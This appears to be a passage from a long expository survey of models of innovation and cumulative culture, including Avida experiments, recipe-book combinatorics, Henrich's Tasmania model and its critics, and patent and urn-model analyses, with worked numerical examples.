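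### Steps that make things worse

In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, 111 genetic changes led from the ancestor to the first organism with EQU. Of these, 45 increased fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The second-to-last change destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that change in the organism with EQU, it lost EQU. Across the 23 populations that evolved EQU, they found three cases in which the final step depended on a harmful change immediately before it.

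Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, tested whether such cases matter by blocking all harmful mutations. Over the long run, populations without these mutations reached significantly lower fitness than ordinary ones. In his account of the work, Covert counts only 36 harmful mutations that later became beneficial, in 50 populations over 45,000 generations each. Only 11 of the 36 were necessary for further progress.

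*On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) describes earlier experiments in which the software first measured each mutated offspring's fitness on a separate virtual processor. If the mutation was harmful, the software either undid it or tried another. Every group of populations treated this way ended with lower typical fitness than the ordinary populations, but each group had at least one population that did as well as the best ordinary ones. Populations could therefore reach high fitness without harmful mutations, but most failed to do so. When Covert also blocked neutral mutations, so that every surviving change had to be an immediate improvement, the populations hardly adapted.

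Raising the mutation rate did not make up for a lack of good stepping stones. Covert, Lenski and colleagues found that much higher and much lower mutation rates both reduced or removed the long-term benefit of harmful mutations.

Arthur and Polak's program keeps only circuits that improve on existing ones in some way. Real inventors often work on new designs that are at first worse than the mature products they will replace, and somebody has to fund that work in the meantime. But inventors can foresee that a poor prototype may lead to a better one, while Avida's organisms depend on the right second mutation arriving before the first one dies out. The Avida experiments may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for inventors to get past a bad intermediate stage.

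### A recipe book with four letters

A recipe book lists which combinations of components are technologies. With one, we can calculate what an inventor can build from a given stock of components without simulating how that stock came about. Fink and Teimouri (2019) use recipe books in *The mathematical structure of innovation* to study what happens when people turn a combination into a new component.

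Suppose there are N possible components and an inventor holds n of them, picked at random. The inventor can make a technology that needs c components only if they hold all c. When n is fairly large, the chance of this is close to (n/N)^c. An inventor with half of all components can make about a quarter of the two-component technologies but only about 3 percent of the five-component ones.

The usefulness of a component therefore depends on how many others the inventor holds. In an invented example, glue appears in ten two-part technologies and a microchip in 1,000 five-part ones. Someone with a tenth of all components can use glue in one technology on average (10 × 0.1) and the microchip in only 0.1 (1,000 × 0.1⁴). Someone with half of them can use glue in five and the microchip in more than 62. The microchip overtakes glue when the inventor holds a little over a fifth of the components. Fink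 and three other co-authors had examined such reversals in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2017). An inventor who always picks the component that is most useful now would collect too many components like glue and too few like the microchip, which become more useful later.

Fink and Teimouri's worked example uses the letters a, b, c and d as components and the ten English words that they can spell as technologies. Order and repetition don't matter, so *dad* needs only a and d. One word needs a single letter, five need two letters and four need three. With two random letters, the expected number of words is

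1 × 2/4 + 5 × 1/6 = 1.33

because a given letter is among the two half the time, and a given pair one time in six.

They then add *ad* as a fifth component. *Dad* now needs one component instead of two, and *bad* needs two instead of three. Four words need one component, five need two and one needs three.

| Components held | Words from four letters | Words after adding *ad* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
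| 2 | 1.33 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 5 | | 10 |

The new component helps an inventor who has few components but hinders one who has almost all of them. Part of the disadvantage comes from a rule in the second calculation that every word containing *a* and *d* must use the ready-made *ad*, so someone who has the two letters separately can't spell *dad*. This rule is artificial, because real manufacturers can usually still build an assembly from its parts.

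Ready-made assemblies matter more for larger technologies. Fink and Teimouri break GPS down into at least 13 basic components, or into three if someone has already built atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. If an inventor has an 80 percent chance of having each item, the chance of having all 13 is about 5 percent, while the chance of having all three is 51 percent.

Too many ready-made assemblies are a nuisance, like Lego bricks glued together in unhelpful ways. Fink and Teimouri tested possible new components in three recipe books: 38,970 English words, 56,498 cooking recipes and 1,363 multi-drug therapies. Of more than 65 million combinations of up to five ingredients in the recipes, only 9,839 would increase the number of dishes a cook could expect to make. When they added the best pair in each book as a new component and repeated this 20 times, the number of things an inventor could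 make rose 2- to 28-fold.

Between 97 and 99 percent of the helpful combinations were complete technologies rather than fragments. Fink and Teimouri take this as evidence that people build new technologies from existing ones. But the test is biased towards complete technologies, because turning a technology into a component makes it easier to obtain, even if no other technology uses it. In the drug data, about 1,360 of the 1,381 helpful combinations are complete therapies, which is almost every therapy in the database. These therapies would probably have passed the test even if no doctor had ever built a new therapy on an old one.

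### More inventors, same order

A recipe book doesn't record time, so it can't show how much time extra effort saves. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, measured this directly by adding inventors to a modified version of Arthur and Polak's program. One, two, four or eight agents built circuits separately and, after every trial, shared whatever was worth keeping. The agents had 16 needs to meet, including adders of one to eight bits, and a run ended when they had met them all or completed 100,000 trials.

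None of the 20 single-agent runs finished in time, and only two of the 20 two-agent runs did. Eleven of the 19 four-agent runs and all 20 eight-agent runs finished. The median time was about 94,000 trials with four agents and 51,000 with eight, so doubling the number of agents made the work about 1.8 times as fast.

The runs can also be compared after equal amounts of work. After 400,000 circuits in total, 11 of the 19 four-agent runs and 10 of the 20 eight-agent runs had finished. Extra agents were thus almost as good as extra time. Suyama and Sato nevertheless conclude that a larger group is not enough to speed up innovation, which is hard to square with their own results. They are on firmer ground when they report that inventions at first fell short of a proportional speed-up and later nearly caught up. They attribute the shortfall to the simpler circuits that have to come first. (Their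 account of improvements to existing circuits is inconsistent: they describe the speed both as proportional to the number of agents and as rising with roughly its square root.)

Eight agents are too few to show where the speed-up stops. Suppose ten stepping stones have to appear in order, and each circuit has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being the next one. These numbers are invented, but they roughly reproduce the time that eight agents took. Agents can use a stone only in the trial after it appears, so ten stones take at least ten trials, however many agents there are.

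| Agents | Average number of trials | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
| 8 | 50,000 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 405 | 988 |
| 40,000 | 16 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 40,000 |

More agents shorten the wait for each stone, but the stones must still be found in order. As long as the average wait is thousands of trials, a thousand agents are almost a thousand times as fast as one. A million agents are no faster than 400,000, because with 400,000 the next stone already appears in nearly every trial. The minimum is ten trials, which is ten days if a trial takes a day and ten years if it takes a year.

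Digital organisms also have to take their steps in order. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed closely, EQU appeared after about 4,400 generations at the ancestor's pace. The shortest route to EQU in any of the 23 successful populations had 51 genetic changes. At one change per generation, even an enormous population would need 51 generations to follow that route. Lenski and colleagues did not vary the population size, so their experiment can't show how quickly larger populations would approach this limit.

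Brute force can sometimes replace an intermediate step. A lock with 20 on-off switches has about a million settings. If it clicks when the first ten switches are right, a thousand people can open it in about two rounds by trying those ten first and then the other ten. Without the click, a million people can still open it in one round by each trying a different setting. Similarly, 90 million attempts might be enough to build a 2-bit adder without first building a full adder. For the 8-bit adder, no feasible number of attempts would make up for the missing intermediate circuits, so the agents have to find each one in turn.

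Each attempt takes almost no time on a computer. At a month per test, as in the printing-press town, one team would need about 34,000 years to test the roughly 400,000 circuits in a typical eight-agent run. Inventors would need far fewer tests because they understand their components, and Arthur and Polak acknowledge that people rarely invent by random combination nowadays. Like extra agents, good judgement shortens the time needed to find each stepping stone, but getting below the ten-trial minimum would require a route with fewer stepping stones.

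## Modelling what is learned and lost: transmission and population size

In Suyama and Sato's simulation, agents shared every useful circuit as soon as a trial ended, so they never had to learn how a circuit worked or lost one because its inventor died. Most of the models described so far also assume that a discovery, once made, stays available to everyone. The TAP equation can include losses, but only as a fixed fraction of the stock, regardless of how people learn.

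In the printing-press town, someone has to know the proportions of type metal and how hot to pour it, and that person will eventually die. If the apprentices remember only part of the method, the next generation starts with a worse alloy and may no longer be able to make movable type. Transmission fidelity is how accurately and completely knowledge passes from one holder to the next. When it is high enough, each generation can add to what the last one knew. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture and compare it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but can't slip back.

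### Keeping what people have found

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared four processes that change a population's stock of cultural traits, such as tools and techniques. Novel invention creates a trait from scratch, combination joins existing traits, modification refines one, and loss removes one. In their model, small changes in how faithfully traits were passed on had the largest effect on whether culture accumulated. Modification and combination had less effect, and novel invention hardly mattered. Of the three processes that produce new traits, they found combination the most important for progress.

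A hypothetical example shows how fidelity can have such a large effect. In each generation, a community invents two techniques from scratch, adds 5 percent to its stock by combining and modifying techniques it already has, and fails to pass on some old ones. If it passes on 90 percent, it loses 10 percent and gains 5, so the stock shrinks by 5 percent a generation before counting the two inventions. The stock settles at 40 techniques, where the two inventions offset that 5 percent loss.

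| Share of techniques passed on | Stock with 2 inventions from scratch | Stock with 20 inventions from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | settles at 40 | settles at 400 |
| 94% | settles at 200 | settles at 2,000 |
| 96% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Ten times as many inventions from scratch make the final stock ten times as large but do not remove the limit on it. Higher fidelity does remove the limit, and so would raising the rate of combination and modification from 5 percent to 11, even at 90 percent fidelity. Whether fidelity matters more than combination therefore depends partly on how much each can vary in practice. If ten times as many people also produced ten times as many combinations, growth would exceed the losses in every row.

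The 5 percent gain is a simple form of feedback, since a larger stock produces more new techniques. According to Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Enquist and colleagues used feedback between transmission and creativity to explain why culture has grown exponentially. In such a model, good transmission both preserves techniques and allows later ones to build on them.

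*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a threshold for fidelity in simulations where brains and learning evolve together. If most individuals started out learning from others, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85. If they started out learning mostly by themselves, the threshold was close to 1. The simulation was deliberately designed to make social learning hard to evolve, so these thresholds may be too high.

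### Copying the best of N people

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, linked the loss of a skill to the number of people who learn it. In his model, each of N people has some level of skill at a task such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

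Skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. If the most common skill level is a and β measures the spread, the average is a + βε, where ε ≈ 0.577. The teacher is the most skilled of N people and has an expected skill of a + β(ε + ln N), which is β ln N above the average.

A copier's skill also follows a Gumbel distribution with spread β, but its most common value is α below the teacher's skill. The average copier is a little above that value, at α − βε below the teacher. The change in average skill from one generation to the next, Δz, is the teacher's lead minus the copier's loss:

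Δz = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Average skill rises only if N is greater than

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β is higher for skills that are harder to copy. If it is 7, N* = e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With fewer, even the best learner is usually not good enough to make up for what the next generation fails to copy. A larger spread β helps because it makes lucky improvements bigger.

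The next table applies the formula to three skills. The last three columns give the change per generation in units of β.

| α/β | Learners needed | 1,000 learners | 4,000 learners | 40,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +4.2 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.5 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

Multiplying the population by ten always adds 2.3β to the rate of progress, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The logarithm comes from the exponential upper tail of the Gumbel distribution, and it appears in Jones's model for the same reason. An increase of 2.3β can decide whether a skill survives when the population is near the threshold, but it is small relative to the rate of progress when the population is far above it.

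With 1,000 learners and α/β at 7, a skill takes about 41 generations to improve by 20β. With 10,000 learners it takes about seven, and with a million about three. A thousand times as many people make progress only about 15 times as fast, since each generation must learn the skill before the next can copy it. Henrich notes that a time step could also be a season in which the same toolmakers copy one another, which would shorten every wait but leave the ratios unchanged.

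### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the archaeological record of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools by his count, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 about 7,000 years ago to 15:1 about 3,000 years later, and bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also vanished from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, although some archaeologists think the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer.

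Henrich's model can produce such a mixture. When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the first skill in the table still improves, but more slowly, while the second starts to deteriorate. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, counting only adults of one sex in a population of about 4,000. Isolation would have reduced the number of people Tasmanians could learn from, leaving too few to maintain the hardest skills.

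A cold climate doesn't explain Tasmania's simple toolkit well. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar climate but made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the model and the history. They note that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one required little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Yet Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If isolation destroyed the hardest skills, Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making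 bone points.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the other criticisms but left Tasmania for a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on a single case. That may be true, but the objection seriously weakens Tasmania as evidence. Henrich lists many missing technologies, but any that Tasmanians never had can't be counted as skills they lost.

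### Who copies whom

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or everyone copies the most common behaviour, they find no link between population size and skill. If people copy at random, the link appears only over a limited range of population sizes.

Henrich had already considered learners who copy the best person with probability p and a parent otherwise. In his formula, this multiplies the rate of change by p but leaves the threshold unchanged. Henrich and colleagues therefore regard copying only from parents as a special case. They cite evidence that people first learn from their parents, then switch to someone more successful when they see one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

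But the formula implicitly assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents, since it gives no change in average skill when p is zero. If they lose as much as other copiers do, only those who copy the expert have a good chance of matching the expert, so the threshold applies roughly to the number of people who copy the expert, not to the whole population. With α/β at 7, a population in which half the learners copy the expert needs about 1,230 people instead of 616. If only one in 20 copies the expert, it needs about 12,300. Population size still matters if children do lose skill this way, but small societies should lose far more skills than Henrich's formula predicts.

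Vaesen and colleagues also object to Henrich's assumption that people change to a simpler technology when a skill declines. People might instead practise more, or keep using an old fishing net that now catches 90 fish a day rather than 100. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, add that the result depends on the definition of complexity. Population size mattered much less when they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how strongly the parts of a thing depend on one another.

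### Testing the effect of group size

Studies of real societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported an effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But larger societies also have more specialists, which could produce the same pattern.

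Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The theory is about how many people share information, and a band of 50 hunters may learn from thousands of others through its neighbours. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any small group with complex tools might have learned from distant groups. A convincing test would need a measure of contact that doesn't come from the tools.

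Laboratory experiments let researchers control who sees what. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in larger groups, in partly connected groups, and where people can teach or talk. Partial connection can help because groups that share everything may all settle on the same early solution, whereas separate groups can develop different solutions and combine them later. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Derex and three co-authors as demonstrating the Tasmanian effect.

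*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from an experiment with paper planes. Participants either worked alone or could learn from one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over the experimental generations when participants had one plane to study, but not when they had two or four, even though this gave them better designs to learn from. An exploratory analysis suggested that studying several planes at once had overloaded participants' memory.

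The improvement with one plane was no larger than among people who worked alone, so it may have come from practice rather than copying. Four planes are also far too few to test a threshold of several hundred learners. The experiment is better evidence that studying more examples takes attention, which Henrich's formula does not account for.

### Why gains and losses come in bursts

In Henrich's model, each skill improves or declines separately. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* instead models innovations that depend on one another, in several populations that people can move between. The number of cultural traits in a population is then a polynomial function of its size, so small changes in population can have disproportionately large effects on the number of traits.

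Suppose a village of 100 people can maintain ten basic tools, a village of 200 can maintain 20, and every pair of basic tools gives one combined tool. The smaller village has 45 combined tools and the larger one has 190, so doubling the population multiplies the number of combined tools by more than four. If the larger village discovers one more basic tool, it gains 20 combined tools at once. If it instead forgets one of its original 20, it loses 19 combined tools. An archaeologist might see long periods of little change interrupted by sudden gains and losses, even though basic tools come and go one at a time.

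Migration can have the same effect, because newcomers bring tools that the locals can combine with their own. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* also allows some combinations to increase the number of people the land can support, and the larger population can then maintain more traits. In this kind of model, a population ten times as large can have far more than ten times as many technologies. But this large gain comes only after people have learned enough of the basic tools to combine them, which takes time.

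### When learning uses up a lifetime

Mesoudi changed Henrich's model so that advanced skills are harder to copy. In his version, the loss in copying rises with the skill that the previous generation has reached. If the two are proportional, average skill z changes by −αz + β(ε + ln N) per generation and stops rising at

z = β(ε + ln N)/α

With Mesoudi's values (N = 100, α = 0.2, β = 0.05), the ceiling is about 1.3. It rises to 1.9 with ten times as many people and to 3.0 with a thousand times as many.

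His second model shows more directly how people divide their time between learning and inventing. Technologies form a single chain, and each person must learn every earlier link before trying to add one. In one set of runs, a person has 1,000 units of effort to use in a lifetime. Copying a link takes 5 units, and each attempt to invent the next one takes 10. About half of these attempts fail.

The first generation has nothing to copy, so each person makes 100 attempts and adds about 50 links. The second generation spends 250 units copying these, which leaves enough for 75 attempts and adds about 37 more links. As the chain gets longer, copying takes up more of each life. Someone who has copied 198 links has 10 units left, enough for one more attempt, but copying 199 leaves only 5, which is too few, so the chain stops growing at 199 links.

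The next table compares different numbers of inventors at these costs. It assumes that everyone copies the previous generation's longest chain, and it leaves out the quality of each link.

| Generation | One inventor | Best of 1,000 inventors | Unlimited inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 66 | 100 |
| 2 | 88 | 113 | 150 |
| 3 | 116 | 145 | 175 |
| 4 | 137 | 167 | 187 |
| 5 | 153 | 181 | 193 |

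With more inventors, one of them is more likely to have an unusually lucky run of attempts. But even the luckiest must first copy the chain, which takes as long for a thousand people as for one. A thousand inventors pass 150 links one generation earlier than a single inventor, and an unlimited number reach 150 in the second generation. The limit is 199 links however many inventors there are, but halving the time needed to copy each link raises it to 397.

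Larger populations find better versions of each link in Mesoudi's simulations, but this benefit also has a limit. Each link has 100 possible versions. Populations of more than about 100 gained almost nothing from additional members when learners picked the best available version of every link, but the gains continued up to about 1,000 people when learners copied everything from the most successful person.

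Mesoudi also lets the costs fall as culture accumulates, since new instruments can make discovery easier and printing can make knowledge easier to acquire. Growth is then slow at first and rapid later, but it still stops because he sets a minimum of one unit for each cost. A person with 1,000 units can therefore know at most 1,000 links. The minimum is an assumption, though a reasonable one as long as people have to do the learning.

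*A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* argues that low-fidelity transmission also limits how much a culture can hold, because people who receive incomplete knowledge must spend time reinventing the missing parts. Better teaching can therefore prevent losses and leave people more time to invent new things.

### The burden of knowledge

The burden of knowledge is economists' term for the growing amount that people must learn before they can add anything new. Much of the evidence comes from Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of the recipe model. As Mesoudi reports, he studied 294 scientists and inventors who produced Nobel-winning work or notable inventions. The age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Productivity after 40 fell in the same way in both periods, so most of the lost productive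 years came from the start of careers. The average age at which Nobel winners received their doctorates also rose by four years.

Mathematics is an example of how such a delay could arise. British children aged five to seven learn arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars developed around 2000 BC. At 16 to 18 they learn calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century. Students who reach measure theory, which dates from around 1900, are at least 22. According to Mesoudi, even master's students learn nothing that mathematicians discovered much later than that.

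Longer training doesn't prove that there is more to learn, since universities may lengthen courses for other reasons. Knowledge can also become simpler. Nobody has to master the Babylonian base-60 number system before learning to multiply. Mesoudi's chain leaves out such shortcuts because every learner has to acquire every link.

It also leaves out the division of labour. A printer can use paper without knowing how to make it, and a team can combine skills that no single member has time to learn. The growth of research teams that Jones mentions in his work on recipes fits this explanation. Specialisation relaxes the limit on what a society can know, but it reduces the number of people who learn each skill. In Henrich's model, a population of 6,160 learners is ten times as large as it needs to be to sustain a skill with α/β of 7. If it divides into ten equal groups of specialists, each group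 is only just large enough, unless the extra practice makes the skill easier to pass on.

Specialists still have to wait to learn one another's results. Suppose each of the three steps leading to the printing press takes its minimum of one year, and a new team needs two years to master the result of one step before starting the next. The press then takes seven years instead of three, however many teams the town hires. A single team carrying out all three steps would avoid the two training periods, but its members would need all the necessary skills between them. Better teaching would also shorten the time between steps, whereas more inventors would shorten only the search within each step.

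*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* applies a similar model to learning that involves algorithms. People have limited effort to spend and copy from the most successful of their neighbours in a network. Each act of copying uses some of that effort and takes a person only one stage further. Someone ten stages behind a neighbour therefore still has ten stages to learn, even if an algorithm immediately finds the ideal neighbour to copy.

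## Checking against the record: why innovation grows steadily

Models of recombination imply that the number of possible inventions grows explosively. The technology codes on American patents, for example, could form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion triples. But recorded innovation has grown far more slowly and steadily. Income per person has grown at a remarkably constant rate for a hundred years, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*.

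Steady innovation can mean that a country adds the same number of inventions every year, which makes the growth rate of its stock fall, or that the stock grows at a constant rate, which requires the yearly number to rise. Income can grow steadily in either case, as it does in Kortum's model with a constant number of patents each year and in Jones's with a rising number.

### New codes and new combinations

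Youn and colleagues counted American patents, the technology codes on them and the distinct sets of codes. They illustrate the method with five patents. The first has code A, the second and third have A and B, the fourth has C, D and E, and the fifth has only E. These patents contain five codes but only four distinct sets, because the third patent repeats the second.

From 1790, all three counts grew exponentially for about 80 years. After about 1870, new codes became much rarer. Inventors had used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and the system had only about 161,000 when Youn and colleagues wrote. New sets of codes kept pace with patents throughout. About 60 percent of patents introduced a new set, and the rest reused an old one.

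Inventors have thus come to rely more on combining existing components. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12 percent of recent ones. But we can infer little from the constant 60 percent about how fast combinations could grow. Each patent has one set of codes, so the number of recorded sets can't exceed the number of patents, even if trillions of sets are possible.

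The slowdown in new codes is less certain than it looks. When the patent office creates a code, examiners also add it to any older patents that fit. A code created in 1990 may therefore first appear in the data in 1850, which lowers the count of new codes in recent decades. The early surge also came partly from the first American patentees rushing to patent technologies that already existed.

### How patent counts mislead

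The growth law that fits patent data depends heavily on the period. In 2014, Solé and colleagues compared the yearly number of new American patents with the accumulated total, N. During the industrial revolution, the yearly number was roughly proportional to N, which gives exponential growth. From then until the late twentieth century, it was proportional only to the square root of N, which gives much slower growth. In the data from 1980 onwards, it was roughly proportional to N², which gives hyperbolic growth, and their fitted curve reached infinity in 2027.

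They had already warned that choosing the period was difficult and that patent-office policy had distorted the series. When Solé, Amor and Valverde published the work as *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (2016), they left out the date and explained that they did not intend the model to reproduce the patent series. A forecaster in 1985 would have had no reason to expect an explosion, since American inventors received about as many patents that year as in 1915.

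Patents are also an imperfect way to count technologies. Youn and colleagues explain that engineers can't patent a jet engine but can patent its many components, because American law limits each patent to one closely integrated invention. A complicated machine may therefore count dozens of times. The codes on a patent leave out the older technologies the invention needs, so they can't measure depth. Firms take out some patents for strategic reasons, and others have no commercial value.

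### Swedish products and Wikipedia articles

Trade journals record innovations independently of patent offices. Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, collected 3,086 innovations that 1,493 Swedish organisations brought to market between 1908 and 2016. Taalbi drew these innovations from edited articles in two engineering journals, excluding advertisements and press notices. The collection includes 54 of the 71 major engineering innovations on one independent list and 40 of the 49 on another.

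Taalbi points out that the combinatorial puzzle also applies to individual firms. If a firm with twice as many products had four times as many pairs to exploit, it would keep pulling ahead of its rivals until it made nearly every innovation in the country. This has not happened in Sweden. In Taalbi's main estimate, a firm's yearly number of innovations is almost exactly proportional to its past total (the exponent is 0.997). A firm with ten past innovations launches a new one about every five years, and a firm with 100 launches almost two a year, so the larger firm stays ahead but does not grow at a faster rate.

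The number of product types a firm has made grows more slowly than its total number of innovations, in proportion to that total raised to the power 0.587. A firm has made about four types by its tenth innovation and 15 by its hundredth. The chance that its next innovation is a new type falls from about 23 percent after the tenth to 9 percent after the hundredth.

These two results suggest how much faster firms could grow if they could test everything. In Taalbi's model, a firm can combine each past innovation with each of its product types. The number of these combinations grows as the firm's total past innovations to the power 1 + 0.587, or about 1.6. Firms with few innovations come close to this, with an exponent of about 1.5, before the relationship becomes proportional. Taalbi interprets the change as Weitzman's switch from a shortage of ideas to a shortage of resources for testing them.

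The exponent of one is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Taalbi got an exponent of 0.65 when he averaged firms with the same number of past innovations, and between 0.86 and 1.02 after allowing for how widely and deeply firms searched. He also had no data on research staff or spending. A firm with many past innovations may innovate more because it has more components to combine, or because past sales pay for a larger laboratory. The slowdown in new types is also partly unavoidable, because he used a fixed list of product categories and a firm can enter each only once.

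*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract 54,079 innovations up to 1999 from English Wikipedia. Worldwide, the number of innovations rises sharply from the eighteenth century onwards, and innovations per person have increased enormously over the very long run. The pattern is very different in individual countries. Innovations per person stagnated in Britain after the first industrial revolution and in Germany after the 1930s, but rose steadily in the United States.

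Income did not follow these national counts closely. Australia, Canada and Spain have always had few innovations per person but have become fairly rich, and Japan grew rapidly after the war with a modest number of innovations. Buera and colleagues find that a country's growth rises after it innovates more, and also after the world's leading innovator does. Steady income growth in one country can therefore depend on a rising flow of ideas in another country.

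Wikipedia has its own biases, since its editors may split recent technologies into more articles than old ones. Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patents and found no strong bias towards English-speaking countries, but the comparison covers only the late twentieth century. Their dates can also be doubtful. They date the high-pressure steam locomotive to 1836, in an example meant to show that the method works, although Richard Trevithick ran one in Wales in 1804. The data are good enough to show a worldwide acceleration but probably not to tell an exponential curve from a hyperbolic one.

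### An urn that gains new colours

In the data from Sweden, new types become rarer as innovations accumulate. Many other records of human activity show the same pattern, known as Heaps' law, in which the number of distinct items grows as a power of the total number of items, with an exponent below one. In a long book, for example, most words near the end have appeared before. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014) found the pattern in texts, online music listening, Wikipedia edits and the tags people attach to web pages. They explained it using the urn model with triggering, a simple version of the adjacent possible.

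Each colour in the urn stands for a possible idea, word or technology. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back with ρ extra balls of that colour. If the colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls also go in, each of a new colour. The extra copies make familiar things more likely to recur, and the new colours represent the possibilities that a first discovery opens up.

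For example, let ρ = 2 and ν = 1, and start with one red ball. The first draw must be red. Two more red balls go in, along with a blue and a green one, so two of the five balls now have undrawn colours. If the second draw is blue, two more blue balls go in, along with a yellow and a white one. The chance of drawing a new colour is now 3 in 9. If the third draw is red, only two red balls go in, and the chance falls to 3 in 11.

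A first-time draw increases the number of undrawn colours by ν, since it uses up one and adds ν + 1. Every draw, new or not, adds ρ copies of something familiar. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018), in *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion*, derive what happens after a large number of draws, n:

- if ν is less than ρ, the number of distinct colours grows as n^(ν/ρ)
- if ν is greater than ρ, it grows in proportion to n, at (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) new colours per draw
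- if they are equal, it grows as n/log n

In the example, the exponent is 1/2, so a hundred times as many draws give ten times as many colours. The approximate formula gives 58 colours after 10,000 draws and 577 after a million, although luck in the first few draws can change these numbers considerably. About one draw in 350 produces a new colour after 10,000 draws, and about one in 3,500 after a million. New colours become rarer even though the number of undrawn colours keeps increasing, because undrawn colours make up a shrinking share of the urn. After a million draws, there are nearly 600 undrawn colours in an urn with two million balls.

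The urn can also match the rate at which American patents introduce new sets of codes. It gives this rate, 0.6 new colours per draw, with either ρ = 1 and ν = 4 or ρ = 3 and ν = 9. Matching individual codes in the same patents requires quite different values, so the parameters depend on what the researcher counts as new. Individual codes may not follow Heaps' law at all. Their number rises rapidly and then almost stops growing, which looks more like an urn with a large, fixed number of colours. Tria and colleagues show that the count in such an urn rises in a straight line and then levels off.

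### From draws to years

The urn allows one draw per step, so each step can produce at most one new colour, even if a billion remain undrawn. The number of discoveries therefore doesn't explode when the number of possibilities does. But a step has no fixed length in days or years. If a hundred people took turns drawing from the same urn, each as often as one person would alone, a given number of colours would appear in a hundredth of the time. If they all drew at once, nobody could draw the colours added by the others until the next round.

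In *The gold-rush effect*, Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026) convert draws into years by adding the number of inventors to the model. Across 1.4 million European patents from 1980 to 2020, the yearly number of patents and the number of active inventors both rose roughly exponentially, while patents per active inventor hardly changed. In their model, discoveries attract newcomers, as finds of gold attract prospectors, and the newcomers then make more discoveries.

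The model's growth rate is the product of three numbers. Each inventor produces about 0.055 patents a year, slightly under half of all patents bring a new combination of codes, and each new combination attracts 1.33 new inventors. The result is growth of about 3.4 percent a year. Growth is exponential because the number of new inventors is proportional to the number of new combinations. If it rose only with the logarithm of new combinations, growth would barely accelerate, and if it rose exponentially with them, the model would diverge.

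A sudden ten-fold increase in inventors would immediately produce ten times as many patents a year, but the growth rate would remain 3.4 percent, so each later yearly total would arrive about 68 years earlier. Making every inventor ten times as productive would instead raise the growth rate to 34 percent, until there were no more people to recruit.

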